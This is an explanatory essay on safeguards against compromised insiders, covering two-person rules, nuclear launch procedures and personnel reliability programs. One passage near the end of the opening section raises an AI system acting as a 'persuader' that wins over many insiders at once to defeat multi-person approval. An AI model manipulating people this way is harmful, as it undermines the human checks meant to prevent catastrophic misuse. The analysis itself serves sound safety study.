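# Two-person rules, personnel reliability programs and separation of powers as safeguards against compromised insiders

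## Compromised insiders and the safeguards against them

Two-person rules, personnel reliability programs and the separation of powers are meant to keep any single person from misusing a dangerous power. Armed forces apply the first two to people who handle nuclear weapons, and constitutions apply the third to governments. All three address the risk that comes from having to trust someone with access. A weapon that nobody can fire is useless, so its owner has to give some people the means to use it, and an outsider may then bribe, threaten, deceive or persuade one of them. Fences and guards help little against that person, who already has permission to be inside.

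An *insider* is a person with authorized access to a facility, system, weapon or decision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues guidance on nuclear security, lists three advantages that insiders have over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. One of these can be enough. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (current edition 2020) gives the example of a headquarters manager who has little physical access but can order material sent elsewhere. Insiders can also choose when to act, or spread an act over months so that no single step looks alarming.

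A *compromised insider* is an insider who serves someone else's harmful end, knowingly or not, through bribery, coercion, conviction, deception or persuasion. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, bulk material disappeared unnoticed, which Bunn and Sagan take as a sign that insiders were involved there too. These findings suggest that outsiders rarely steal nuclear material without an insider's help, though they do not show that insiders steal often.

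### Routes to compromise

Money is the most familiar route to compromise. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019), which covers nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), cites Bruce Hoffman and colleagues' 1990 study of 62 insider crimes in other industries. In that study, 85 percent of the insiders who conspired with outsiders had financial motives, as did 92 percent of those who conspired with other insiders and 68 percent of those who acted alone.

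People can be coerced even if they have no weakness to exploit. In Northern Ireland in 2004, robbers took the families of two bank managers hostage to get a vault open. Other insiders act out of conviction, as two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards did when they killed her in 1984 after her crackdown on Sikh separatists. A grievance was probably the motive when someone put coolant into the oil of a safety generator at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California in 2012. An aggrieved employee can do such damage without outside help, but a recruiter can also exploit the grievance. Insiders can also be deceived, sometimes by just an email with a harmful link that seems to come from a trusted sender. Finally, a terrorist group may persuade someone who already works at the target to help it.

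Deception and persuasion are easy to confuse. A deceived insider is wrong about what the act is or who ordered it, while a persuaded insider may know exactly what the act is and has come to think it right, or at least worth doing. In practice the routes also combine, as they did in Northern Ireland, where the robbers came to the managers' homes dressed as policemen.

The mix of motives also changes over time. Schouten cites a US Defense Department study of espionage in which 47 percent of the spies of 1947–79 acted for money alone, compared with 74 percent in the 1980s and only 7 percent in 1990–2007. In the last group, 57 percent spied out of divided loyalties and 22 percent out of disgruntlement. The study covers people who leaked secrets, and its figures stop in 2007, so it is a loose guide to who might misuse a weapon or a reactor. Still, a screener who had learned in the 1980s to look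 mainly for debts would have been looking for the wrong warning sign ten years later.

### Why malice is not needed

Official definitions have often assumed that a dangerous insider intends harm. Bunn and Sagan criticize the IAEA's 2008 guidance for making this assumption. It defined an insider as an adversary with authorized access, and an adversary as someone who performs or attempts a malicious act. Their counterexamples include Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control computers of the Ignalina nuclear power plant to show that its security needed work and in the hope of a reward. Screening for disloyalty or terrorist contacts would not have found him.

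The 2020 edition is better because it defines an insider as someone with access who could commit, or facilitate, "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts", and adds the category of *unwitting insider*, whom an adversary exploits without the insider's awareness. But its examples come from computer security (a clicked link, careless use of social media), and the definition still requires somebody's intentional, unauthorized act. An officer who receives a false but convincing account of an emergency, follows every procedure and approves what the procedure allows has broken no rule. The wrongdoer is whoever made up the emergency, and that person may be nowhere near the site.

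The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) goes further and counts harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". However, its *Defining Insider Threats* attributes unintentional threats to negligence or accident, and intentional ones to a wish for personal benefit or a personal grievance. This leaves out an insider who has no grievance and seeks no gain, but acts deliberately because someone else made a good case for it. CISA does, though, list terrorism, which has political aims, among the forms that insider threats take.

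"Insider" and "insider threat" have no settled definitions; Schouten mentions a review that counted 42 definitions of the two terms. Official guidance on insider threats is broadening. In September 2026 CISA revised its guide for organizations for the first time since 2020, and according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees.

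### Three safeguards and what each takes for granted

A *two-person rule* requires at least two authorized and competent people to be present for an act, or to consent to it. Where one person alone could tamper with something critical, an operator can also declare a *no-lone zone*, where nobody may be alone. The IAEA asks that both people have a clear view of each other and of the material, and that each know the work well enough to spot a wrong step. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that the forces guarding Russia's nuclear weapons work in threes rather than pairs. The rule assumes that the two people will not fail together, but the IAEA warns that long friendship or association can make a pair complacent, and it advises managers to rotate the teams.

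*Personnel reliability programs* certify people for sensitive duty, evaluate them continually and remove those who no longer qualify. The warning signs listed by the IAEA include debts, a worrying ideology, a desire for revenge, dependence on drugs or alcohol, and severe unhappiness at work or at home. Assessors draw on criminal, financial and medical records and on what colleagues have noticed. These checks work only if signs of unreliability appear in time. Bunn and Sagan point out that many thieves at guarded non-nuclear sites gave no sign of untrustworthiness until long after they were hired, because they turned to crime only once they were on the job. Records also can't show what a loyal employee would do if kidnappers held their family. Deception is even harder for these programs to catch, since an officer who is tricked into a harmful act may be just as sober, solvent and loyal that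 day as on the day of certification.

The *separation of powers* divides public authority among bodies that can block or remove one another, as when a legislature refuses an executive money or votes to remove its head. It is relevant when the compromised insider is at the top, where no superior is left to certify that person and one officeholder may have *sole authority*, the power to order an act without anyone else's consent. The IAEA recommends a similar measure on a smaller scale, called separation of duties, in which managers split up a job so that no single insider has enough access, authority and knowledge to complete a harmful act. But employees who divide a job still share an employer and a boss, whereas separate institutions are supposed to have different interests, so that a move that suits one gives another a reason to object. If a common party, paymaster or belief unites their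 members, they lose that reason even though the institutions remain formally separate.

### How several approvers can fail as one

Designers often write approval rules in the form *k-of-n*, meaning that any k of n designated people must consent before an act goes ahead. If two particular officers must both agree, the rule is 2-of-2. If any two from a roster of ten will do, it is 2-of-10. A roster is convenient because people fall ill and go on leave, but it lets the attacker win over any two of the ten instead of two particular people. The attacker can still succeed after eight refusals, unless someone who refused also reports the approach. Raising k makes a harmful act harder to push through, but it also lets a smaller group block a necessary one.

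Counting approvers in this way is of little use without knowing the *dependence* among them, the degree to which one person's failure makes another's more likely. Ten people who all follow the same respected colleague may provide hardly more protection than that colleague alone. Bunn's article is a reply to Sagan's earlier argument that guards are unlike the spare components of a machine. Guards may check less carefully because someone else is also checking, a tendency called *social shirking*, whereas a backup pump does not become less reliable because the main pump is running. Bunn accepts the point but questions how strong the effect is. He observed that no public data existed on this, and that more guards also bring benefits, including enough people to run a two-person rule.

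A *common-mode failure* occurs when one cause defeats several safeguards or people at once. Bunn gives the example of five guards facing three attackers. If one guard is secretly on the attackers' side, the whole force is in serious trouble, whereas one turncoat among twenty guards should make little difference. For people who approve decisions, the common cause can also be a forged order that reaches all of them, a false briefing, or an argument that each of them independently finds convincing. The vault in Northern Ireland opened only for two managers acting together, but one gang got past this safeguard by using the same method on both.

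### The design basis threat

No operator can afford to defend against every conceivable attacker, so regulators choose a *design basis threat*, the attacker a system must be built to defeat, specified by numbers, equipment, tactics and inside help. Bunn calls the choice inevitably political because it determines how much operators must spend and how much risk everyone else must accept. US nuclear weapons facilities must defend against a larger threat than commercial power plants, and some lower-risk nuclear sites have no design basis threat to meet.

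The effectiveness of a two-person rule depends on the number of insiders. In theory, the rule works against one insider, but it may do nothing against two who cooperate and happen to be the two people on duty.

Specialists have taken the second possibility much less seriously than the first. Bunn and Harrell (2014), in *Threat Perceptions and Drivers of Change in Nuclear Security Around the World*, report a survey they ran in 2012. They approached experts in all 26 countries that had nuclear weapons or enough weapons-usable material to call for the highest level of security, and received answers from 16 of them, plus Norway and Australia, which held smaller amounts. Most respondents managed security at a site or worked for a national regulator. On the question of how many attackers to expect, 18 experts from 15 countries gave ratings for their own country:

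| Rating | Single insider | Small group of insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Highly credible | 9 | 1 |
| Somewhat credible | 2 | 3 |
| Modestly credible | 7 | 8 |
| Incredible | 0 | 6 |

Three of these experts were from Russia and two were from the United States. When answers are averaged by country, the rating for a single insider is "highly credible" in nine of the 15 countries, though the American average only just rounds up to that level. No country's average for a group is that high. One of the two Americans gave the only top rating for a group.

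Some of the scepticism may reflect different understandings of "credible". Bunn and Harrell inferred from conversations that some respondents called a threat not credible when they meant that their sites would defeat it, while others judged only whether anyone might try it. Bunn and Harrell still thought the answers complacent, because roughly one in ten of the crimes that Hoffman's team collected was a conspiracy of insiders. The published American design basis threat for theft includes a conspiracy among employees in any position. The experts from Hungary, India and Norway each described their own country's version as comparable, yet each rated a group of insiders as not credible. Such countries may have the requirement on paper while few people there believe in the threat it describes.

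Several insiders can be compromised without conspiring with one another, or even meeting, if the same outsider wins each of them over separately. A human recruiter who tries this has limited time and risks exposure with every approach. Those limits may be less of a constraint on a *persuader* (a person, organization or AI system that tries to win insiders over by communication) that can hold many conversations at once. Assessing the three safeguards therefore means asking both how well they have worked against the compromised insiders that institutions have actually faced and whether they would work against a persuader with many targets.

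## The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

### Where the rule came from

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of America's nuclear weapons to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. During the 1950s the armed forces gradually took custody of them, spread them among bases around the world and kept more of them ready for use. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* describes how civilian control partly eroded in those years. According to the article, the "two-man rule", which required two people to act at the same time, dates from the late 1950s.

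In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), a memorandum for the RAND think tank, Fred Iklé proposed putting locks on nuclear weapons and adding sensors to keep a warhead from firing outside an authorized use. He later recalled, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), that until 1957 American weapons had no safety locks and a single airman with access to a weapon could have set it off. He remembered recommending coded locks and a rule that two people always be in charge of critical controls. By his account, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force then had every recommendation carried out.

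A service can post a second person almost at once, but locks take longer because somebody has to design them, pay for them and fit them to thousands of weapons. The *permissive action link* is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from arming or firing until someone enters an authorized code. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist, saw it as a solution to a problem in NATO, where allied troops worked close to American weapons, because with the lock someone could have a weapon without being able to use it. The early version that he showed to a congressional committee already included the two-person rule, since two custodians entered a four-digit code and neither knew all of it.

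President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to install such locks. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic person might try to fire one. Kennedy's June order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962), covered every weapon already with NATO commands or due to go there, including those meant for American forces. Fourteen months later, officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding about the missiles based in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

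A lock can stop two thieves as well as one, provided they don't have the code. A competent second person can notice that a technician has damaged a cable or skipped a step, which a lock can't detect.

### The Air Force rule in force today

The US Air Force calls its version the *Two-Person Concept*. The current text is a chapter of its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), amended in 2022. ("Surety" is the military's word for safety, security and control together.) It replaced a separate instruction, the service's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013). In January 2026 the service renewed the short parent directive, the U.S. Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), without restating the rule there. A month later, the commander at Spangdahlem, a US base in Germany, still told munitions units to comply with the 2020 chapter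 in Spangdahlem Air Base's *Nuclear Surety Standards* (2026).

The stated aim of the two-person rule has become more modest. In 2013 it was to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act on a weapon, whereas now it is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The newer wording fits the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), whose glossary says that to "prevent" an event means to minimize its possibility, with no absolute assurance.

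The two-person rule covers nuclear weapons, nuclear weapon systems (a weapon plus whatever delivers and supports it) and *critical components*, the hardware and software whose corruption could weaken control over a weapon. A component can be under the rule from manufacture until destruction. Units must mark no-lone zones at their internal entry points but may not put up signs outside, where strangers could use them to identify important buildings.

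A team consists of at least two people. The commander authorizes them, and their supervisor verifies that each one:

1. holds certification under the personnel reliability program;
2. knows the surety requirements of the task;
3. can promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure;
4. has completed surety training, which recurs every 15 months and includes a closed-book test with a pass mark of 80 percent;
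5. has an assignment to that particular task.

The second person must be able to detect a wrong act. A guard who doesn't know what a technician should do after opening a panel could watch an entire act of sabotage without recognizing it. Each member must also be able to check the other. If only the senior member could recognize a wrong step, the senior would in effect be alone. The term "incorrect" covers honest mistakes as well as malice, which probably helps, because a team member can stop a colleague without accusing anyone of treason. Team members have a duty both to stop the act and to report it.

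The Air Force also restricts who may pair with whom. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and the person controlling entry to a zone may not team up with someone inside it. A visitor who doesn't qualify needs two escorts, because the visitor can't count as one of the pair. At allied bases, foreign nationals may serve on a team if their own country runs an equivalent reliability program.

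People with access to "Sigma 14" information, which includes scenarios for bypassing a weapon's protections, are also barred from serving on a team that could reach a weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense requires each military service to keep track of these people. They often understand the weapon best and would make excellent second observers, but the department has evidently decided that it is more important to keep people who know how to defeat a weapon from having the chance to do it.

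### Violations and emergencies

Personnel must report a violation of the Two-Person Concept whenever someone was alone in a no-lone zone and had an *opportunity* to damage or tamper with a weapon or anything else the concept covers, even if they did neither. This standard is sensible because skilled tampering may leave no trace. It also means the person reporting only has to establish where a colleague was and what was within reach, without judging the colleague's motives.

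For the same reason, losing sight of someone isn't always a violation. A member of a larger team may use a lavatory inside the zone if nothing critical can be reached from it and the others know where that person is and why. Team members may also briefly lose sight of each other when constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible.

The rule doesn't apply in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. War-plan exercises don't count as emergencies, and the unit must report what happened. Such an exception is hard to avoid, because an airman shouldn't have to let a fire reach a warhead while waiting for a partner. But it makes the rule depend on what the people present believe, so an outsider who could convince them of a false emergency might get around the rule without recruiting any of them.

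The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) allows commanders to deviate from safety rules, including the two-person rule, in an emergency. Even then, no one may use a weapon or hand one to foreign forces without a valid and properly authenticated order.

### How crews agree to a launch

During maintenance the second person mostly watches. A launch requires both people to act.

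America's Minuteman III missiles stand in unmanned silos, and crews control them from underground launch control centers. Each center has two certified officers on duty. Both must confirm that an execution order is genuine before they start an enable or launch command. One may sleep during the shift, but both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act at certain times, such as when the container holding the authentication materials is unlocked or a visitor is in the room. The rules make an exception for visits by a few senior commanders if several conditions are met.

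Two officers in one center might still conspire, or be wrong together, so the Air Force adds a check between crews. At least two centers in a squadron must normally be able to monitor each missile and *inhibit* it (block its launch). A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized command must begin inhibiting at once. A launch command from a single center counts as one vote and starts a timer, which must run for at least 30 minutes to give other crews time to notice and step in. A matching vote from a second center removes the need to wait.

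Two people inside a launch center must agree to launch, but one center's approval can then be enough if no other center objects for half an hour. The looser rule between centers makes sense if an attack might leave only one center working, but it stops a rogue crew only while another crew is watching and able to respond. When only one center can still monitor and inhibit a missile, the crews must switch to special single-center procedures or make the missile safe.

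The U.S. Air Force forbids any individual to hold a combination of codes and devices that would reveal what is needed to enable or launch a weapon. The same ban applies to the teams that carry and install the launch codes. Most of the two-person rule guards against one person acting alone, but the ban on teams also guards against two people working together.

The officers check that the order is genuine, not whether it is a good one, and the president has sole authority to give it. The U.S. Air Force has its safety designers treat targeting data as valid once it arrives through national command channels. If something went wrong further up and produced a harmful order with correct codes, both officers in every center would have the same reason to obey it, so requiring a second officer, or many more, would add almost no protection.

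On the B-2 bomber, the pilot and the mission commander have separate consent panels. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (2024) requires crews to keep the switches on both panels off, with their covers down, wired and sealed, until they have authority to prepare the weapons for release. It also takes two qualified people to start the engines of a loaded bomber, tow it or taxi it. Bombers have an advantage over missiles because taking off doesn't commit the crew to an attack. Crews can take off to escape an imminent attack with their weapons still in a safe configuration and wait for orders in the air.

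A single-seat fighter has no room for a second person. The Air Force does not let a pilot with only interim certification fly one that carries nuclear weapons. When an allied pilot will fly the aircraft, an American custodian must stay in the area until someone with authority releases the weapon. After that, the remaining safeguards are the lock and the pilot's reliability.

A submarine on patrol has no neighboring crew that could cancel its launch, so its own crew must provide the check. The captain can't fire the missiles alone. Other officers help authenticate the order, and technicians elsewhere in the boat carry out part of the launch. The US Navy has classified its missile fire-control technicians as "critical" personnel, meaning that together with others they can bring about a launch. More people must consent than in a missile center, though they all serve under one captain and have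 been cut off together for weeks. During the Cold War, American missile submarines also had no lock that required an outside code, because their crews had to be able to respond after an attack had destroyed much else. The Navy added such a control in the 1990s.

### Three people in Russia, often one at American power plants

In the Russian practice of working in threes, which Bunn mentions in his article on guards, a supervisor watches two workers. The supervisor has nothing else to do, whereas two people working as a pair often have to watch each other while doing their own jobs. An attacker also has to win over three people instead of two, if any one of them would otherwise raise the alarm.

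Adding a supervisor to the two workers helps less if the supervisor is compromised. Workers who are used to taking orders may carry out a harmful one without recognizing it, so one person could carry out a plot that seems to need three. The supervisor is also another insider who learns the layout and routine and might later be recruited. The US Air Force requires at least two people but also tells commanders to keep the number involved in a weapon operation as low as the work allows.

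Civilian nuclear plants in the United States, by contrast, have no general requirement that people work in pairs in the *vital areas* that hold safety equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, relies mainly on screening employees, observing their behavior and controlling who enters these areas. The sabotage at San Onofre is an argument for a two-person rule, since a competent companion would have made it much harder. But plant staff go through vital areas all day, and pairing them would cost money, expose more people to radiation and perhaps delay an operator who has to reach a valve quickly. A reactor also has backup safety systems, so damage to one component need not cause a disaster. Backups offer less protection if one person could disable both a system and its backup from the same room, and a plant could adopt the two-person rule for those rooms alone.

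### Choices for a designer

A two-person rule can require the second person either to be present or to actively consent. Presence suits work with hundreds of small steps, which nobody could approve one by one, but it treats silence as approval. To object, an observer has to notice the problem, feel sure enough of it and interrupt a colleague. When active consent is required, a person with doubts can block the act by doing nothing, which is far easier, and has a definite moment at which to think. But an organization can only ask for consent to acts that have such a moment, and people who consent forty times a day will soon do it by habit. The 30-minute timer requires doubters to act again, because a crew in another center has to do something in order to object.

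The two members of a team can be of equal or unequal rank. A senior member brings experience and makes it clear who is responsible, but the junior one may take the senior's confidence as proof that all is well, or may fear that objecting would hurt their career. Equals probably find it easier to contradict each other, but they may be friends who trained together and picked up the same bad habits. Missile crews use a sort of compromise in which one officer commands but both must authenticate the order, so the commander's rank can't replace the deputy's check. In other settings, a designer could get much the same effect by letting any member's objection stop the work until someone outside the team has looked into it.

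Hardware or procedures can enforce a two-person rule. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) gives the hardware example of the older Titan II missile, which would launch only if two keys were turned at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Such a barrier works even if both officers are tired or one has persuaded the other to leave. But it can't prevent a launch for a bad reason if both officers agree to turn their keys. Procedures cost less, and people can adapt them to jobs that no engineer foresaw. But crews can also stop following them, as happened at Minot Air Force Base in 2007, when a bomber left with nuclear missiles that nobody had noticed.

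The Air Force sometimes substitutes one kind of enforcement for the other. When workers have removed the critical components from a launch control center for maintenance, a single qualified person may watch the relevant door if two combination locks secure the entrance and no one person knows both combinations. Seals are a cheaper aid. A wire seal on a panel doesn't keep anyone out, but it shows the next crew that someone has been there. Missile crew members work in pairs to inspect their seals at every changeover.

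The case for requiring active consent, with physical enforcement, is strongest for an act that is rare, takes place at a known moment and could be catastrophic. Long and varied work such as maintenance will have to depend mostly on a second person's presence and on procedure, and the observer's competence matters more in such work than any engineered safeguard.

### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never otherwise, which specialists call the *always/never dilemma*. *Nuclear Surety* (2020), a U.S. Air Force doctrine publication, describes a similar "usability paradox". An enemy must believe that the weapons are ready for rapid use, but they must not be so usable that one person or a mechanical fault could set them off. The Air Force's goal reflects this tension, since it seeks the maximum surety "consistent with operational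 requirements".

Some invented numbers illustrate the drawback of requiring an extra person's consent. Suppose that an officer has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to carry out a valid order, because of illness, doubt or a broken switch, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without a valid order. Suppose also that officers fail independently of each other, an assumption that favors the two-person rule.

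| Arrangement | Valid order not carried out | Wrongful launch |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two officers, both needed | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two such crews, either one enough | about 1 in 2,500 | about 1 in 500,000 |

Requiring a second officer makes a wrongful launch a thousand times less likely but roughly doubles the chance that a valid order fails. Adding a second crew brings that chance of failure below its level with a single officer, while giving up only a little of the protection against wrongful launch. Missile squadrons work roughly this way, with strict rules inside each launch center and looser ones between centers, although the power to inhibit a launch gives them some further protection that the table leaves out.

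This kind of redundancy requires money and people, and not every organization can have a second crew. Without one, each person whose consent is required is another person an enemy can kill, cut off or corrupt. A compromised insider can prevent a weapon from being used, or block any other necessary act, by refusing consent.

The historical record provides evidence on only the "never" half of the dilemma. There has never been an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation, as Weaver points out in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, though there have been numerous accidents and close calls. That counts in favor of the safeguards as a set, but it can't show how much the second person contributed, because locks, guards and certification were also in place and nobody knows how many people would otherwise have tried. No government has ordered a nuclear attack since August 1945, so we can only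 guess from exercises how reliably two officers would act together on a real order, as the "always" half requires.

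## Certifying people for nuclear duty

A commander must certify American service members under the Personnel Reliability Program before they can join a two-person team that works on nuclear weapons. The Defense Department set up the program in the early 1960s. The main rules are in the department's manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022). The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) adds requirements for that service.

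### From nomination to certification

A lieutenant on an Air Force Minuteman missile crew holds a *critical* post, the higher of the program's two categories, because crew members can help launch a missile. Technicians also hold critical posts if they have access to a weapon and the technical knowledge to interfere with it in a way that normal monitoring could miss. *Controlled* posts are for people who get close to weapons without that knowledge, such as crane operators, and for many guards. Workers on the base whose jobs don't involve nuclear weapons, such as cooks, need no certification.

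The *certifying official*, usually the unit's commander, checks the lieutenant's security clearance. A critical post requires eligibility for Top Secret information, normally based on an investigation that closed within the past five years. A controlled post requires only Secret eligibility. Investigations are repeated every five years. Some people in nuclear command and control must also take random polygraph tests.

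A medical officer then reviews the candidate's medical, mental health and dental records and tells the commander about anything that might affect her reliability. The officer must evaluate her in person only if the records are inadequate. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, listed a physician's examination and standardized psychological testing among the reforms the program had not adopted. The current manual still doesn't require either for every candidate.

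The commander reads the candidate's personnel file and looks for other local information about her conduct. The candidate takes a drug test, which the Air Force repeats every calendar year for certified military members. The commander must also interview her personally, separately from any routine briefing for newcomers, and explain that she must report anything about herself or her colleagues that could affect reliability.

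The final decision is what the Department of Defense calls an "overall common sense judgment". The commander considers the candidate's personal conduct, mental health, finances, criminal record, drug and alcohol use, and any sexual harassment or assault, security violations or misuse of computers. Circumstances can mitigate most of these concerns. Debts from a medical emergency, for example, count for less than gambling debts. But drug dealing, a revoked clearance or any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks rules a candidate out. So does the commander's loss of confidence in the candidate, which lets a commander remove someone without proving misconduct.

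Discretion on this scale is hard to check afterwards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed 54 personnel files at one nuclear site and found six people who had used drugs before joining. The files didn't record why officials had accepted them, according to GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992).

### Interim certification

If the unit needs the lieutenant before investigators finish, the commander can give her *interim certification*. She must complete every other step and already have a favorable investigation on record, though that investigation can be older or less thorough than the post normally requires. The unit marks her interim status on entry lists and badges.

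The manual doesn't explain why two people with interim certification may not form a team, but the likely reason is that neither would have a finished investigation. Suppose a finished investigation would expose a serious problem in 1 in 100 people with interim certification, and 1 in 1,000 fully certified people have a problem that investigators missed. If the problems are independent, both members would be unsuitable in 1 in 10,000 pairs with only interim certification, but in 1 in 100,000 pairs with one interim and one fully certified member. The gap would be wider if an adversary placed two recruits in a unit while their investigations were still open.

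### Keeping, losing and regaining certification

Once the lieutenant is on a crew, the commander must have enough personal contact with her to keep evaluating her work and her behavior on and off duty. She has to let officials see records such as police and credit reports. If she has spent time away from normal observation, the commander must check on her in other ways, such as another interview or a call to a former supervisor.

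| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Certifying official | 3 months at first, extendable in 3-month steps to 1 year |
| Decertification | Certifying official, with the approval of a higher reviewing official | Written reasons within 15 working days; reviewing official's findings within 15 working days |
| Reinstatement | Head of the military department or agency | No fixed period, but the cause must have ended and she must go through the full initial screening again |

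Suspected suicidal behavior leads to suspension until a mental health assessment is complete. Someone who loses certification because of an alcohol use disorder must finish intensive treatment and a year of aftercare, then get a favorable psychological evaluation, before asking to return.

A second official must review every decision to decertify someone, but the manual requires no such review when a commander certifies someone or keeps them certified. The rule therefore does more to protect individuals from unfair commanders than to protect the weapons from lenient ones. Commanders who are short of staff have a reason to be lenient, and Abrams quotes a warning that some commanders had used mentally unstable people for short-term duties.

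The program also depends on people reporting their own problems. GAO describes removal as non-punitive and notes that people under stress can ask to step aside temporarily. A sexual assault victim can keep the assault confidential, because the rules let the medical officer recommend suspension without telling the commander why. But decertification goes on a person's permanent record, and an officer who expects it to end her career may hide a drinking problem even if her commander says decertification isn't a punishment.

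### The 2014 cheating scandal and the nine essential elements

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators found the cheating while looking into drug possession. They eventually implicated dozens of officers, some for cheating and others for knowing about it but not reporting it. Commanders had used the scores to decide whom to promote, so officers felt they had to get perfect scores.

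These officers all held critical posts, so commanders had certified each of them as having integrity and sound judgment. No outsider had recruited them, and cheating on a test is far less serious than misusing a missile. But the same pressure had affected many certified people at once, and colleagues who were supposed to report one another mostly didn't. The two-person rule also requires officers to catch a partner's mistakes, and the cheating may have left some less able to do so.

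That year the Secretary of Defense ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces in response to several incidents. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) reports that the reviewers found the reliability programs too complex and burdensome. Inspections were so frequent and intrusive that units concentrated more on preparing for them than on making sure their people were reliable. The Joint Staff and the services then agreed on nine essential elements. Anyone in a nuclear post must:

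1. be a US citizen;
2. hold a security clearance, with a new investigation every five years;
3. be fully qualified for the position;
4. have a commander verify their reliability before they start;
5. be under continuous observation by peers, supervisors and the commander;
6. pass a check of their personnel file;
7. undergo a medical evaluation;
8. have a personal interview with the commander who will judge them;
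9. show the character and competence for the job, including allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons.

Most of this was already in the program, and the larger change was in how it was administered. Inspectors began to spend less time auditing files and more time asking people how they would handle particular scenarios. The Air Force also had a central office review many newcomers' records, because commanders outside the nuclear field had been applying the standards too strictly or too loosely.

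### The Energy Department and pathogen laboratories

The Energy Department, whose laboratories and plants design and build the warheads, used to have two programs of its own. The Departments of Defense and Energy's *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989) describes one for employees with critical duties in the weapons program and another for people who guarded, transported or had direct access to large amounts of nuclear material, or who ran the reactors that produced it. In 2004 the department merged them into the Human Reliability Program, whose rules are in part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

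The Energy Department's rules are stricter in several ways. Employees must renew their certification every year, after separate reviews by a supervisor, medical staff, management and personnel security officials. New candidates take a standard psychological test and have an interview with a psychologist, and employees face random tests for alcohol as well as drugs. Having several reviewers makes the outcome less dependent on one commander's opinion. But the reviewers look mostly for the same problems as military reviewers do, such as illness, addiction, dishonesty and security risks.

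American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have a looser system. The FBI checks whether anything in a person's background, such as a serious criminal conviction, legally bars them from access. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, including the anthrax bacterium, have also had to assess people's suitability before granting access and monitor them afterwards, though each laboratory designs much of its own assessment. The government tightened these rules after the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, had mailed the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a formal national reliability program, partly because it found little evidence that such measures could predict who would misuse a pathogen.

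### Who loses certification

In 1975, the military program covered 119,625 people and decertified 5,128 of them, or 4.3 percent, according to official figures that Abrams collected. The rate stayed between 4 and 5 percent until 1983 and then fell to around 3 percent. In 1988, commanders decertified 2,294 of 82,736 people.

Abrams attributes the decline mainly to drug testing and the "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981. The Department of Defense and Department of Energy also credit drug testing, along with better recruits. Drug abuse was the largest single cause of the 66,133 decertifications from 1975 to 1990, at 30 percent. Another 20 percent were for mental, physical or character traits; 16 percent for courts-martial, convictions or contempt for authority; 15 percent for poor attitude; 10 percent for alcohol; and 8 percent for negligence.

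The 1,900 decertifications in 1990 don't support Abrams's inference that at least that many unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time, because commanders removed those people over a whole year, some of them for a bad attitude or negligence. Nor can we tell from the figure how many unreliable people remained. A low rate could mean that the force was healthy or that commanders weren't noticing much. None of the published categories counts people who had come to serve an outsider, so we can learn little from the rates about how well the program catches them.

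Between January 1989 and January 1990, four certified men connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State killed themselves or other people. Recent reviews had found nothing that might have led to decertification, although there had been warning signs in at least two of the cases. GAO recounts that colleagues of a Marine who killed himself on guard duty had heard him talk about suicide but thought he was joking. Another man, who killed three people and then himself, was known among his peers for drinking heavily and carrying an unauthorized handgun. A Pentagon official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of problems through reports from peers. The Defense Department then made such reporting an explicit obligation.

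Commanders can also remove people who would have been suitable. In early 2016 the Air Force moved its security forces to a separate reliability standard, tied to its rules on who may carry a weapon. It reviewed 3,167 security forces members who had earlier lost certification or failed to get it. According to GAO, the Air Force found that 2,628 could regain eligibility; the other 539 could not and had to retrain for another job or leave the service.

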